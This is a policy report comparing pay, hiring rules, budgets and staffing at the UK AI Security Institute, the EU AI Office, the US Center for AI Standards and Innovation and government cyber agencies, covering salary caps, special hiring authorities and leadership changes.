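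The regulator and AISI devised "Class Approvals" to avoid this. A class approval lets the department fill several posts of one type without naming the people beforehand or seeking permission each time. In exchange, AISI agreed to conditions on which roles it could fill and how it would choose people, including technical and behavioral interviews. It must also report regularly on the appointments. The pilot began with a small number of posts. The regulator raised the limit as it gained confidence in AISI's reporting and has since extended the method to other organizations.

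The approvals change how AISI hires but do not directly affect what it pays. Applicants for the biological-models scientist job still face a take-home test, four interviews and then security vetting at two levels, so AISI is unlikely to match the one-week standard for that role.

The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, publishes the names of people hired this way at or above the minimum salary for a director. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025, which includes a few appointments reported that October, lists 33 people. Fifteen of them, including research and software engineers and the heads of testing and alignment, had 24-month temporary appointments at AISI. The other 18 were on secondment, most of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator for five to eight months.

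"Pay Band 2" is the director's grade, but the regulator also uses the term for anyone with an equivalent salary, and most of the people listed are not directors. AISI's highest base salary at the time was £68,770, so its engineers almost certainly reached the threshold because the regulator counted their allowances. The list therefore reveals that a named engineer earns at least £100,000, which some candidates may dislike. It omits people whose names the government withholds for confidentiality and everyone paid below the threshold, so more than 15 AISI staff were hired by exception.

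AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made 16 appointments by exception between early July and late August 2024, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT said that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI.

### When the two years end

A temporary appointment under these rules lasts up to two years. In its 2025 cyber advert, AISI asked for people who could stay for at least 24 months, which is the longest it could offer by this route. Three of the 15 people on the list, including the heads of testing and alignment, appear in the first ten days of April 2025. If they started around then, their terms will end around April 2027.

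Someone whose term is ending can apply for a permanent post through open competition. AISI can also ask to extend the appointment, but it needs the regulator's approval again for anyone paid above the salary threshold. One of the ten exceptions allows but does not require departments to make suitable temporary staff permanent, under certain conditions.

AISI has therefore given up permanent employment, one of the usual advantages of public jobs, to hire faster. An AI developer's employees may have no guaranteed term, but they normally have no fixed end date and usually have shares still to vest. AISI researchers know from the first day when their contracts will expire. This matters less to people who plan to spend only two years in government than to people with a mortgage or a visa, and AISI does recruit people who need visas.

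### The case for open competition

Open competition gives the public some assurance that departments hire the best applicants and not the friends of ministers or managers. It also reaches people the hiring team has never heard of. Both matter in AI safety, where many specialists know one another from a few companies, universities and nonprofits. AISI has a particular reason to be careful because it recruits from companies whose models it tests. According to AISI's advert for its director, a rejected candidate who suspects unfair treatment in an open competition can complain to the regulator.

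Hiring exceptions became politically sensitive after the July 2024 election, and the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, reviewed how departments had used them that July and August. It was largely satisfied and found fewer exceptions than usual for a period of that length. But it told all departments to justify each exception clearly and to require several stages of approval. When it checked in December 2025, only about half of the organizations had fully adopted its recommendations. The Commission also began publishing monthly lists of the senior exceptions it approves.

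AISI's tests and interviews address much of the worry about merit, since a candidate who cannot do the work is unlikely to pass them. It also advertises many of its technical jobs publicly. The harder objection is that AISI used "temporary" 24-month exceptions to fill two posts it will need for as long as it exists, one running its testing and the other protecting its information. The urgent need that justified these appointments in 2024 becomes less convincing with each renewal. Holding open competitions for the permanent posts before the first terms end would answer this objection, and current staff could apply. AISI has already chosen open competition for its director.

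### Pay at the EU AI Office

The AI Office recruits most of its new technical staff as contract agents, who work for the European Commission for a limited time. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call that closed on September 8, offered an initial one-year contract that could be extended to a total of six years. The technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists in the call all belong to function group IV, the highest group of contract agents.

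New recruits to the group start at grade 13 with less than five years of experience, grade 14 with five to 17 years, and grade 16 with more, according to euemployment.eu, a private guide. An AI security specialist with six years of experience would therefore start in the same grade as one with 16 years, although the more experienced person might start on a higher step within it. There is no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance for scarce skills.

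Staff receive a basic salary plus any allowances they qualify for, such as for moving from another country or having a family. According to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), they pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, hires on the same grades and publishes example salaries. A grade 13 contract agent there has a basic salary of €4,449 a month and takes home €3,856 after deductions of about 13%, or €4,334 with the expatriation allowance.

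For the AI Office itself, the clearest examples come from its first call for technology specialists, in March 2024. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* gave approximate take-home pay for someone who moved to Brussels and lived with a partner:

| Experience and family | Take-home pay per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, no children | €4,180 | €50,160 |
| More than five years, no children | €4,670 | €56,040 |
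| More than five years, two children under six | €6,170 | €74,040 |

Pay for the same job can differ by €1,500 a month because one employee has children and another doesn't. A frontier developer would normally base pay on an employee's skills and other offers.

Comparing salaries before tax makes the AI Office's pay look less competitive than it is, because EU staff pay so little tax. An AISI researcher at the bottom of Level 4, on £85,000, takes home roughly £4,900 a month (about €5,600 at €1.15 to the pound) after tax, national insurance and pension contributions. In Brussels, the experienced specialist without children took home about a sixth less, but the one with two young children took home more. The Brussels figures are two years older, so the gap may now be smaller. AISI's main advantage is at the top of the scale, where it can offer a leading researcher £145,000.

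By 2025, the AI Office's job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that give managers little flexibility to attract people from companies.

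Complaints about low pay date back to the AI Office's first months. In 2024, Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI* reported that many jobs at AISI and the AI Office paid a fraction of industry rates and seemed to suit recent graduates. That description fits the AI Office better, since its first call required a master's degree but only one year of relevant experience, while AISI's first adverts started at £85,000. European officials emphasized the work itself rather than the pay. One told Marketplace (2024) that recruits could tell their children they had helped put AI to good use.

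### Recruitment at the AI Office

In May 2024, the European Commission said the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In the fall of 2025, the office had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds during 2024, some of them from employers such as Google and AISI.

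The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff by mid-2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. It had probably still not reached the 160 it had planned for the end of 2025.

Only about half of the AI Office's staff work in the two units that test models and enforce rules on the companies that make them, because the office also promotes AI research and innovation. On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents from frontier developers, evaluate their models, and fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although the European Commission had told Parliament it had over 40. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people in total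 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

The European Commission expects to add about 40 contract agents in 2027, which would bring the two units to about 111 staff if nobody left and every recruit joined one of them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 staff in these units. In September 2026, eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

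Pay explains only part of the shortfall. The 40 new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the European Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel them. Higher salaries would not fill unfunded posts, and under a fixed budget they would reduce the number of posts. AISI also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

The hiring process also drives candidates away. Applicants have to register in a central database, separately express interest in the AI Office, wait for a manager to select their profile, and pass a multiple-choice test and an interview. The European Commission does not have to offer a job to those who pass the test. Applications for the first technology specialists closed in March 2024, and interviews were likely to continue until the fall. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told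 Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

Contract agents at the EU AI Office must also be EU citizens with a satisfactory command of a second EU language, while AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. The European Commission also faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. In one 2026 call, it particularly encouraged applicants from 14 countries underrepresented among its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but reserved no posts for them. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that Europe has few such experts and that many prefer the US or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

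The office has filled two of its most visible vacancies. It had no head of AI safety from its opening until December 2025, when it appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had taken the job by August 2026. A panel of 60 independent scientists now also advises the office, which gives it some expertise without requiring them to accept a contract agent's salary.

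The AI Office's recruitment has also become more specialized. The 2024 call asked for a degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant field. The 2026 call listed ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who can attack AI systems to test their security and experts in biological or cyber threats who also know AI. That summer the office sought an administrative assistant who might organize interviews and follow up with candidates for its enforcement jobs.

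The offer to those candidates has changed much less. Technology specialists still start on a one-year contract, as they did in 2024, and the European Commission has not added a technical allowance.

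## Pay and hiring rules at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In December 2025, CAISI offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. The upper figure was the legal maximum salary for most federal employees that year, whatever their job. AISI pays above the British civil service scale by adding an allowance, but CAISI has no equivalent. The special powers it is known to use speed up hiring or limit how long people stay, but do not raise pay.

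### The General Schedule and its cap

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. They move up the steps mainly through length of service, and it takes 18 years to get from the first step of a grade to the tenth. The government adds locality pay, a percentage that reflects what other employers in the area pay. In 2025 it was 33.94% in Washington and 46.34% in San Francisco, the two cities where CAISI has offices.

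By law, salary and locality pay together cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior officials. Level IV was $195,200 in 2025. Without the cap, the top step of grade 15 would have paid about $217,900 in Washington and $238,100 in San Francisco. In San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, the cap applied from the third step of grade 15, so employees 16 years apart in seniority could earn the same salary.

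NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has its own version of this system. It groups the grades for scientists and engineers into five broad bands, coded ZP, and ties raises to performance. CAISI recruits into the top two bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V. Applicants need a year's experience at the level of grade 12 for ZP-IV and grade 14 for ZP-V, so the two bands roughly cover grades 13 to 15. The bottom of CAISI's advertised range, $120,579, is what the first step of grade 13 paid in Washington in 2025.

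The pay bands give managers more freedom to set starting salaries. A manager can offer a talented 28-year-old a salary that would take many years to reach on the General Schedule, but cannot exceed the cap.

### What CAISI offers

The December 2025 range comes from NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice for a scientist to evaluate AI systems in real-world use. A 1% federal pay raise in January 2026 increased the cap to $197,200. NIST used the same two bands for its 2026 CAISI job adverts, which covered biological models, offensive cyber work, general frontier assessment and the security of AI agents. Pay for all four jobs should therefore be within about 1% of the December range.

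How this single range compares with developers' pay depends on the job. OpenAI's pay for a biosafety specialist starts at $158,400, so a biologist might earn as much at CAISI as at OpenAI, at least at first. Anthropic's pay for a biological safety scientist starts at $300,000, about 54% above CAISI's December maximum. In security, CAISI's range does not overlap with the developers' ranges. Pay starts at $293,000 for OpenAI's researcher on threats from AI agents and at $320,000 for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team researcher.

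For a biological-models evaluator in ZP-V, CAISI's upper pay band, NIST wanted someone with many highly cited papers who had, for example, created a widely used benchmark or model. A person with that record would also be a strong candidate for the best-paid jobs at an AI developer.

AISI's top technical pay of £145,000 is about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound, so the two institutes pay their leading researchers almost the same amount, although CAISI hires in the more expensive market.

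Some hiring rules also exclude good candidates for reasons unrelated to pay. All CAISI employees must be US citizens. The cyber expert needs a degree in computer science, or another degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing, including calculus. A self-taught hacker who has published many vulnerabilities but has no degree would not qualify. The biological-models job has no degree requirement, because NIST classifies it as information technology and judges applicants only on experience. Résumés for either job are limited to two pages, which is awkward for a scientist who has to show a long publication record.

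### Why the quoted pay caps differ

Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, wrote that federal pay scales "top out around $250,000." The paper is from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. It also gives the $195,200 cap. Both numbers are correct, but they limit different things:

| Limit in 2025 | What it applies to |
|---|---|
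| $195,200 | Salary and locality pay for most federal staff |
| $225,700 | Salary for senior scientific and technical posts, at agencies with an approved appraisal system |
| $250,600 | Salary at the top of the Executive Schedule, mainly for cabinet secretaries |
| $250,600 | Salary, bonuses and awards combined, for staff on the General Schedule |

Bonuses could in theory bring a CAISI researcher's total pay close to the $250,600 limit. Agencies can pay annual bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. They can also give awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval. A 25% bonus on a salary of $195,200 would bring the total to $244,000, which is $6,600 below the limit. A 50% bonus would bring it to $292,800, which is $42,200 over.

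The $250,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what CAISI can offer. Only someone at the top of the salary range who also received the largest bonus that fits would earn that much, and CAISI's adverts do not mention bonuses. Even that person would earn about $49,000 less than the starting salary of Anthropic's biological safety scientist, before counting shares.

### Special hiring authorities

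Federal agencies have several ways to hire or pay people outside the normal rules. CAISI is known to use only some of them.

| Authority | Who can use it | What it changes | Main limit | Known use at CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Agencies filling technical AI jobs, through 2028 | Speed | Normal pay rules apply | Yes |
| Critical position pay | Agencies that get OPM's approval | Pay | 800 posts across the government | None |
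| Senior scientific posts | NIST and other agencies | Pay | $225,700 in 2025 | None |
| Excepted service | Agencies or jobs that OPM exempts | Speed, sometimes pay | Needs a specific exemption | None |
| Term appointment | Agencies with temporary work | Length of service | Four years in CAISI's adverts | Yes |
| Special government employee | Any agency | Length of service | 130 days a year | None |
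| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agencies borrowing from universities, nonprofits and similar bodies | Length of service and who pays | Two years, renewable for two more | None |
| Guest researcher | NIST | Length of service and who pays | No federal salary | On offer |

**Direct-hire authority** lets CAISI hire any qualified person without scoring and ranking every applicant or applying the usual preference for military veterans. Well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs still come first. Mahmood argues that attracting people is now harder than selecting them. For the cyber expert's job, for example, skipping the ranking stage saves little time if only a handful of people with a current top-secret clearance apply.

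**Critical position pay** would raise salaries the most. OPM can let an agency pay more than the normal maximum for a post that needs exceptional expertise, and the President can approve a rate above the top of the Executive Schedule. The whole government is limited to 800 of these posts, so CAISI would have to compete for them with every other agency that cannot fill a specialist job. But CAISI is so small that 20 posts would probably cover most of its technical staff.

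**Senior scientific posts** are for people who do advanced research or technical work without managing a large organization. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, recommends them for CAISI's senior researchers and team leads. At the 2025 maximum, they would pay about $30,500 more than the normal cap, which is less than a third of the gap between that cap and the pay for Anthropic's biological safety scientist.

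**The excepted service** covers jobs that OPM has exempted from normal competition. An agency can approach a particular person for one of these jobs and hire them without ranking other applicants. The Institute for Progress also lists the excepted service as a way to pay above the cap, but the exemption alone does not raise anyone's salary, which depends on the pay rules for the post.

**Term appointments** for CAISI's 2026 recruits can be extended to a total of four years without a new competition. That is twice AISI's limit for temporary appointments, but short by the standards of a federal career. On paper, the federal pension is one of CAISI's main advantages over a developer, but it requires at least five years of civilian service. Recruits who have never worked for the government and leave after four years would get back what they paid in, but no pension.

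**Special government employees** can keep their private jobs while they work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Mahmood suggests using this status to create a reserve of technologists that agencies could call on. It would suit a university virologist who wants to help design a test each summer, but much less so an AI developer's employee, who would be testing either their employer's models or a competitor's.

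**Loans of staff** from universities and nonprofits are another way around the salary cap. The scientist stays on the home employer's payroll, and the two organizations agree on how to split the cost, so CAISI could borrow someone who earns more than it is allowed to pay. RAND and SecureBio already have research agreements with CAISI, according to NIST (2026), and both employ people who test models for biological risk. Companies cannot lend staff under this law. The Pentagon has a separate exchange program with private employers, which Mahmood wants Congress to extend to AI jobs in other agencies.

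Other federal agencies can also lend staff. CAISI chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The task force gives CAISI access to experts in classified and biological work, so it doesn't have to hire them all. The Institute for Progress considers loans a stopgap that would not be enough even for a much less ambitious CAISI.

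**Guest researchers** work at NIST while someone else pays them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, listed this as one way for AI experts to get involved, along with nonprofit collaborations and federal employment. It did not give the number of places. The arrangement would be easy for an academic on sabbatical but not for a software engineer with no other employer.

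In December 2025, OPM also announced the US Tech Force, a government-wide program that places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, so many technologists will at least consider government pay for a short period. However, expressing interest takes little effort, and few of those people are likely to know both virology and machine learning.

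Lawmakers from both parties proposed a similar approach that month in the AI Talent Act, which would create a central team at OPM to run hiring for several agencies together, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025). CAISI could then avoid running its own competitions.

### Budget and headcount

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's actual funding for the year at about $15 million, because the center also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over 2025 and 2026.

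In CAISI's adverts, NIST gives no headcount and describes one team only as "small," but CAISI's size can be estimated roughly from its budget. The Institute for Progress estimates that an employee on $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and $15 million for about 42, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The real number could be higher, because junior staff cost less and staff on loan may cost CAISI nothing. By comparison, AISI has about 200 staff.

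A budget this small would limit pay even if Congress abolished the cap. Thirty scientists on $310,000, the midpoint of Anthropic's pay range for biological safety, would cost $9.3 million in salaries alone. CAISI would have to choose between paying market rates and hiring enough people to cover biology, cyber and everything else it has to test.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources." He said it was hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted them to join the government for "tours of duty." Given the pay, this is a more realistic aim than lifetime careers, but it means CAISI will have to keep replacing people.

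The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, enough for about 77 people on the same assumptions. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, thinks the figure is closer to $100 million. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year as of November 2026, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

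### The threat to probationary staff

Federal employees are normally very hard to fire, but an agency can dismiss new recruits far more easily during their probationary period. The same can apply to experienced staff who move between agencies or become managers for the first time.

In January 2025, on the first day of the second Trump administration, OPM sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing probationary employees. Large-scale dismissals followed across the government in February. Almost everyone at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Firing them would have effectively closed the institute, but this did not happen. OPM later added a paragraph to the memo clarifying that it was not ordering agencies to dismiss anyone.

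New organizations are the most exposed to cuts that target employees on probation, because nearly all their staff are recent hires. Suppose that probation lasts a year and an established laboratory replaces 10% of its staff annually. If the government fires everyone on probation, the laboratory loses a tenth of its staff, while a center that opened less than a year ago loses everyone, regardless of the quality or importance of its work. The government tends to create new organizations for its newest problems, so a cut meant to be the easiest way to save money falls hardest on fields such as AI.

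CAISI's more recent recruits have little more protection. In deciding whether to keep someone after a trial year, the agency may consider their performance, its own needs and whether the job serves the government's goals. A scientist could therefore do excellent work and still lose the job after a change of policy.

CAISI's appointment terms weaken one of the best reasons to accept lower pay. A scientist who accepts CAISI's 2025 maximum salary instead of Anthropic's starting salary gives up about $105,000 a year. A typical federal career would offer a secure job and a pension in return, but CAISI offers a trial year, an appointment of no more than four years and possibly no pension. AI developers can also dismiss people quickly, but they pay enough for employees to save for that possibility.

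CAISI can still offer interesting work, with access to unreleased models from several developers and to classified information. It has to rely more on these attractions if its jobs become nearly as insecure as those at AI companies.

### Legal status

No statute had established CAISI as of March 2026, according to Mahmood. The Commerce Department created it and can rename, reorganize or close it without asking Congress. Abolishing an agency established by statute usually takes a vote in Congress, though such agencies can still face cuts.

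In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, to write the center into law. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he thought it was too early to know what the center would need.

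The bill would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. That would cover half its staff if CAISI has about 30 people. Even the top executive rate is well below what Anthropic pays a biological safety scientist, so the change would narrow the pay gap without closing it. It would probably matter most to people who want to work in government but find the current cap slightly too low.

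A Senate bill, S. 3952, takes a similar approach. It would extend through 2035 NIST's existing, separate power to hire critical technical experts, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). There is no public sign that CAISI has used this power.

### Changes of leadership in 2026

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns left in less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). The Associated Press said the administration had fired the director within days of the appointment. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on July 20, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

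The department gave no reason for Fall's resignation, and nothing on the public record connects it to pay. The department named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting head and said it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, as Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. It had not done so by early November, and Raman was still running CAISI alongside the rest of NIST.

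It has also become less clear whom CAISI's staff work for. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the center were reporting informally to a White House office.

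Some people think being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. A candidate considering a large pay cut has to guess who is right, and would have good reason to wait for a permanent director before accepting.

CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and Congress began asking why in August. This gives researchers another reason to hesitate to join, because those who plan to return to a university or a company after a few years need published work to show for their time in government.

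## Pay at cyber and intelligence agencies

Under a special pay system, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can normally pay cybersecurity specialists up to $292,300 in 2026, and in some cases up to $379,650. The most CAISI can pay anyone is $197,200. DHS hired only 189 people through the system in its first two and a half years. The Defense Department has had its own special pay rules for cyber staff for about a decade. The two programs are the longest-running test of whether governments can fix a shortage of technical staff by paying more.

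### How Homeland Security sets pay

DHS opened its Cybersecurity Talent Management System in November 2021. Under the General Schedule, pay depends on the grade of the job. DHS instead tests applicants, decides what level of work they can do, and sets a salary within the range for that level. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow it to ignore an applicant's previous pay. The DHS system gives no raises for length of service.

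The tests take about four hours, according to a DHS advert that closed in July 2026. Applicants answer online questions about how they work with other people, which require no cybersecurity knowledge, and then take a supervised technical exam at a test center. Those who pass join a pool from which managers can choose for up to a year. DHS does not require a degree, so it could accept an application from a self-taught hacker whom CAISI would have to reject.

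The normal pay limit is the Vice President's official salary, $292,300 (Federal Register, 2026). That is $700 less than the bottom of OpenAI's range for its researcher on threats from AI agents. For exceptional people, DHS can pay up to 150% of the top rate in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. The secretary or a delegate must approve each of these salaries for a named employee. The employee must also give up job security by accepting a renewable appointment, which DHS cannot make permanent while the salary stays that high.

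Few recruits come near either limit. DHS's *Career Level Guide* (2025) lists typical starting salaries:

| Level | Typical experience | Typical starting salary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Up to 2 years | $67,200–$87,000 |
| Associate specialist | 3 years or more | $82,000–$107,000 |
| Senior specialist | 5 years or more | $105,600–$134,000 |
| Staff specialist | 8 years or more | $128,400–$161,500 |
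| Principal specialist | 12 years or more | $153,100–$194,500 |
| Senior principal specialist | 15 years or more | $168,900–$212,500 |

Recruits in Washington get 10% more, but a staff specialist there would still typically start on no more than about $177,700, below that year's $195,200 pay cap for ordinary federal employees. Among technical staff, the higher ceiling mainly affects people with at least 12 years of experience. Hysen (2024), then the department's chief information officer, told Congress that more than half of the system's employees were at the two lowest levels in June 2024.

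Other parts of the package may matter more to younger recruits. DHS can repay up to $16,500 of an employee's student loans each year, to a total of $90,000. For someone earning $80,000, the yearly maximum is worth about a fifth of their salary.

### Hiring under the new system

DHS's Cyber Talent Management System took seven years to develop. DHS aimed to hire 150 people through it in the first fiscal year but had hired only four with a month left, according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). Many interested candidates were beginners, but only about 75 of the jobs were entry-level, according to Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022). Total hires had reached about 80 by April 2023, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023).

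By May 2024, DHS had received nearly 25,000 applications, made about 345 offers and brought in 189 people. It still had almost 2,000 cyber vacancies, although many of the applicants were probably unqualified and a demanding test is supposed to reject people. Hysen admitted that the department had taken too long to start hiring and had missed its targets. CISA, the department's cyber agency, was still using ordinary civil service rules for most of its hiring in 2023, according to Federal News Network.

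The department's inspector general later found that the system had produced several hundred hires instead of the expected 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The inspector general attributed the department's wider trouble hiring cyber and AI staff to inconsistent hiring practices and complicated clearance requirements as well as pay.

DHS's evidence that the system retains staff well is weak. Hysen told Congress that its two-year retention rate was 94%, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry. Only people who had joined by June 2022 could have completed two years by then, and the system had hired just four people by August 2022, too few to yield a rate of 94%. The figure may instead be the share of all recruits who were still there, and most recruits had joined much more recently.

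The system was still open in the summer of 2026. DHS lists CISA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and two headquarters offices as users. In November 2025, ICE's acting chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said he wanted to use it more because it "pays them what they're worth," according to Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). Agencies now use the same pay system to recruit for both network defense and immigration enforcement, and some specialists will care more about which of the two they work on than about the salary.

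### Retention bonuses at CISA

CISA also paid some existing staff extra to stay, but much of this money went to the wrong people. The inspector general found that employees without critical cyber skills had received $21,000 to $25,000 a year, The Record reported. FedScoop reported that 240 recipients had jobs not directly related to cybersecurity. If all of them received payments of that size, the cost was $5 million to $6 million a year. CISA's human resources team did not track who was getting the money.

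The auditors also questioned $1.4 million in back pay to 348 employees. They concluded that CISA had widened eligibility without detailed rules, and that the waste could make it harder to keep the specialists the program was for. CISA accepted all eight of their recommendations, with deadlines in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

### The Pentagon's pay supplements

Congress created the Cyber Excepted Service in the defense authorization act for 2016. Knapp, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Employee Conversions to the Cyber Excepted Service* that most existing employees could choose whether to join. According to Federal News Network's *Despite sluggish rollout, DoD vows to expand new hiring system*, the Pentagon missed its goal of finishing the change by the end of 2018 and had only about five people in its central technology office working full-time on the new system. Federal News Network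 later reported that about 6,500 employees had transferred by the time ten defense organizations were using the system.

Some people had a good reason not to transfer, because members of the new service lack the right ordinary civil servants have to return to their old job after a post overseas. For a family considering three years in Germany, that right could matter more than a raise. The Pentagon asked Congress in April 2026 to extend it to members of the new service, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon asks Congress for new tools to attract, retain cyber talent* (2026).

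The Cyber Excepted Service keeps the federal grades but adds two steps to the top of each. It also allows "targeted local market supplements," which replace the usual locality pay with a larger percentage for people in hard-to-fill jobs. The Pentagon introduced them for nine critical roles, according to DoD's *Cyber Excepted Service (CES) Personnel System* (2022).

The Pentagon's intelligence agencies have a separate personnel system with similar supplements. DoD's *Targeted Local Market Supplement for Selected DCIPS Cyber Certified Work Roles* lists 2026 rates for three jobs that involve planning or carrying out operations inside other people's networks. The ordinary salaries below are estimates that assume Washington's locality pay percentage did not change from 2025.

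| Grade | Ordinary starting pay, Washington | Starting pay with supplement | Increase | Top step with supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $85,400 | $114,831 | 34% | $156,946 |
| 12 | $102,400 | $129,987 | 27% | $177,653 |
| 13 | $121,800 | $154,573 | 27% | $197,200 |
| 14 | $143,900 | $177,286 | 23% | $197,200 |
| 15 | $169,300 | $197,200 | 16% | $197,200 |

The supplement is generous to mid-career staff but does much less for the most senior. Everyone at grade 15 earns $197,200, from the first step to the twelfth, because the Pentagon applies the same cap as CAISI. A grade 13 employee reaches the cap at the tenth step and then has no financial reason to seek promotion. DHS has the opposite problem, with a high cap but ordinary federal salaries for most of its recruits.

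The National Security Agency's civilian staff belong to this intelligence personnel system. The Pentagon does not list which agencies pay these supplements, so the table is only a guide to what an NSA hacker might earn. At these rates, someone starting at grade 13 would earn just under half the minimum salary for a researcher on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

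GCHQ was losing people to technology companies long before frontier AI developers began hiring. Its director at the time, Iain Lobban, told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that internet specialists were leaving every month, some for three times the salary. In its annual report for 2010–11, the committee urged GCHQ to do what it could within existing pay limits. It also asked the Cabinet Office to consider bonuses for specialist skills, as in the US.

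Britain publishes no equivalent of the Pentagon's pay charts, so it is hard to tell how far GCHQ or the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of it, has closed the gap since then. The best recent figures are for the rest of government. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Departments blamed the salaries they could offer and the civil service's recruitment process. GCHQ may do better than these departments because its work is more unusual, or worse because its vetting is stricter.

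### What the agencies offer and what they ask

With the right legal authorization, staff at GCHQ and the NSA can break into a foreign government's network, which would be a crime almost anywhere else. A company's red team can attack only systems whose owners have agreed to it. Agency staff also see classified intelligence about how other countries attack, which no developer can give its employees. People who enjoy this work may find a company's simulated network a poor substitute.

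Cyber and intelligence agencies restrict their staff more than most employers do. GCHQ generally requires British citizenship and Developed Vetting, and it asks applicants to be discreet about applying. Staff normally have to do classified work in secure buildings, so few can do it from home. They also can't publish much of it, which makes it harder to show a later employer what they have done.

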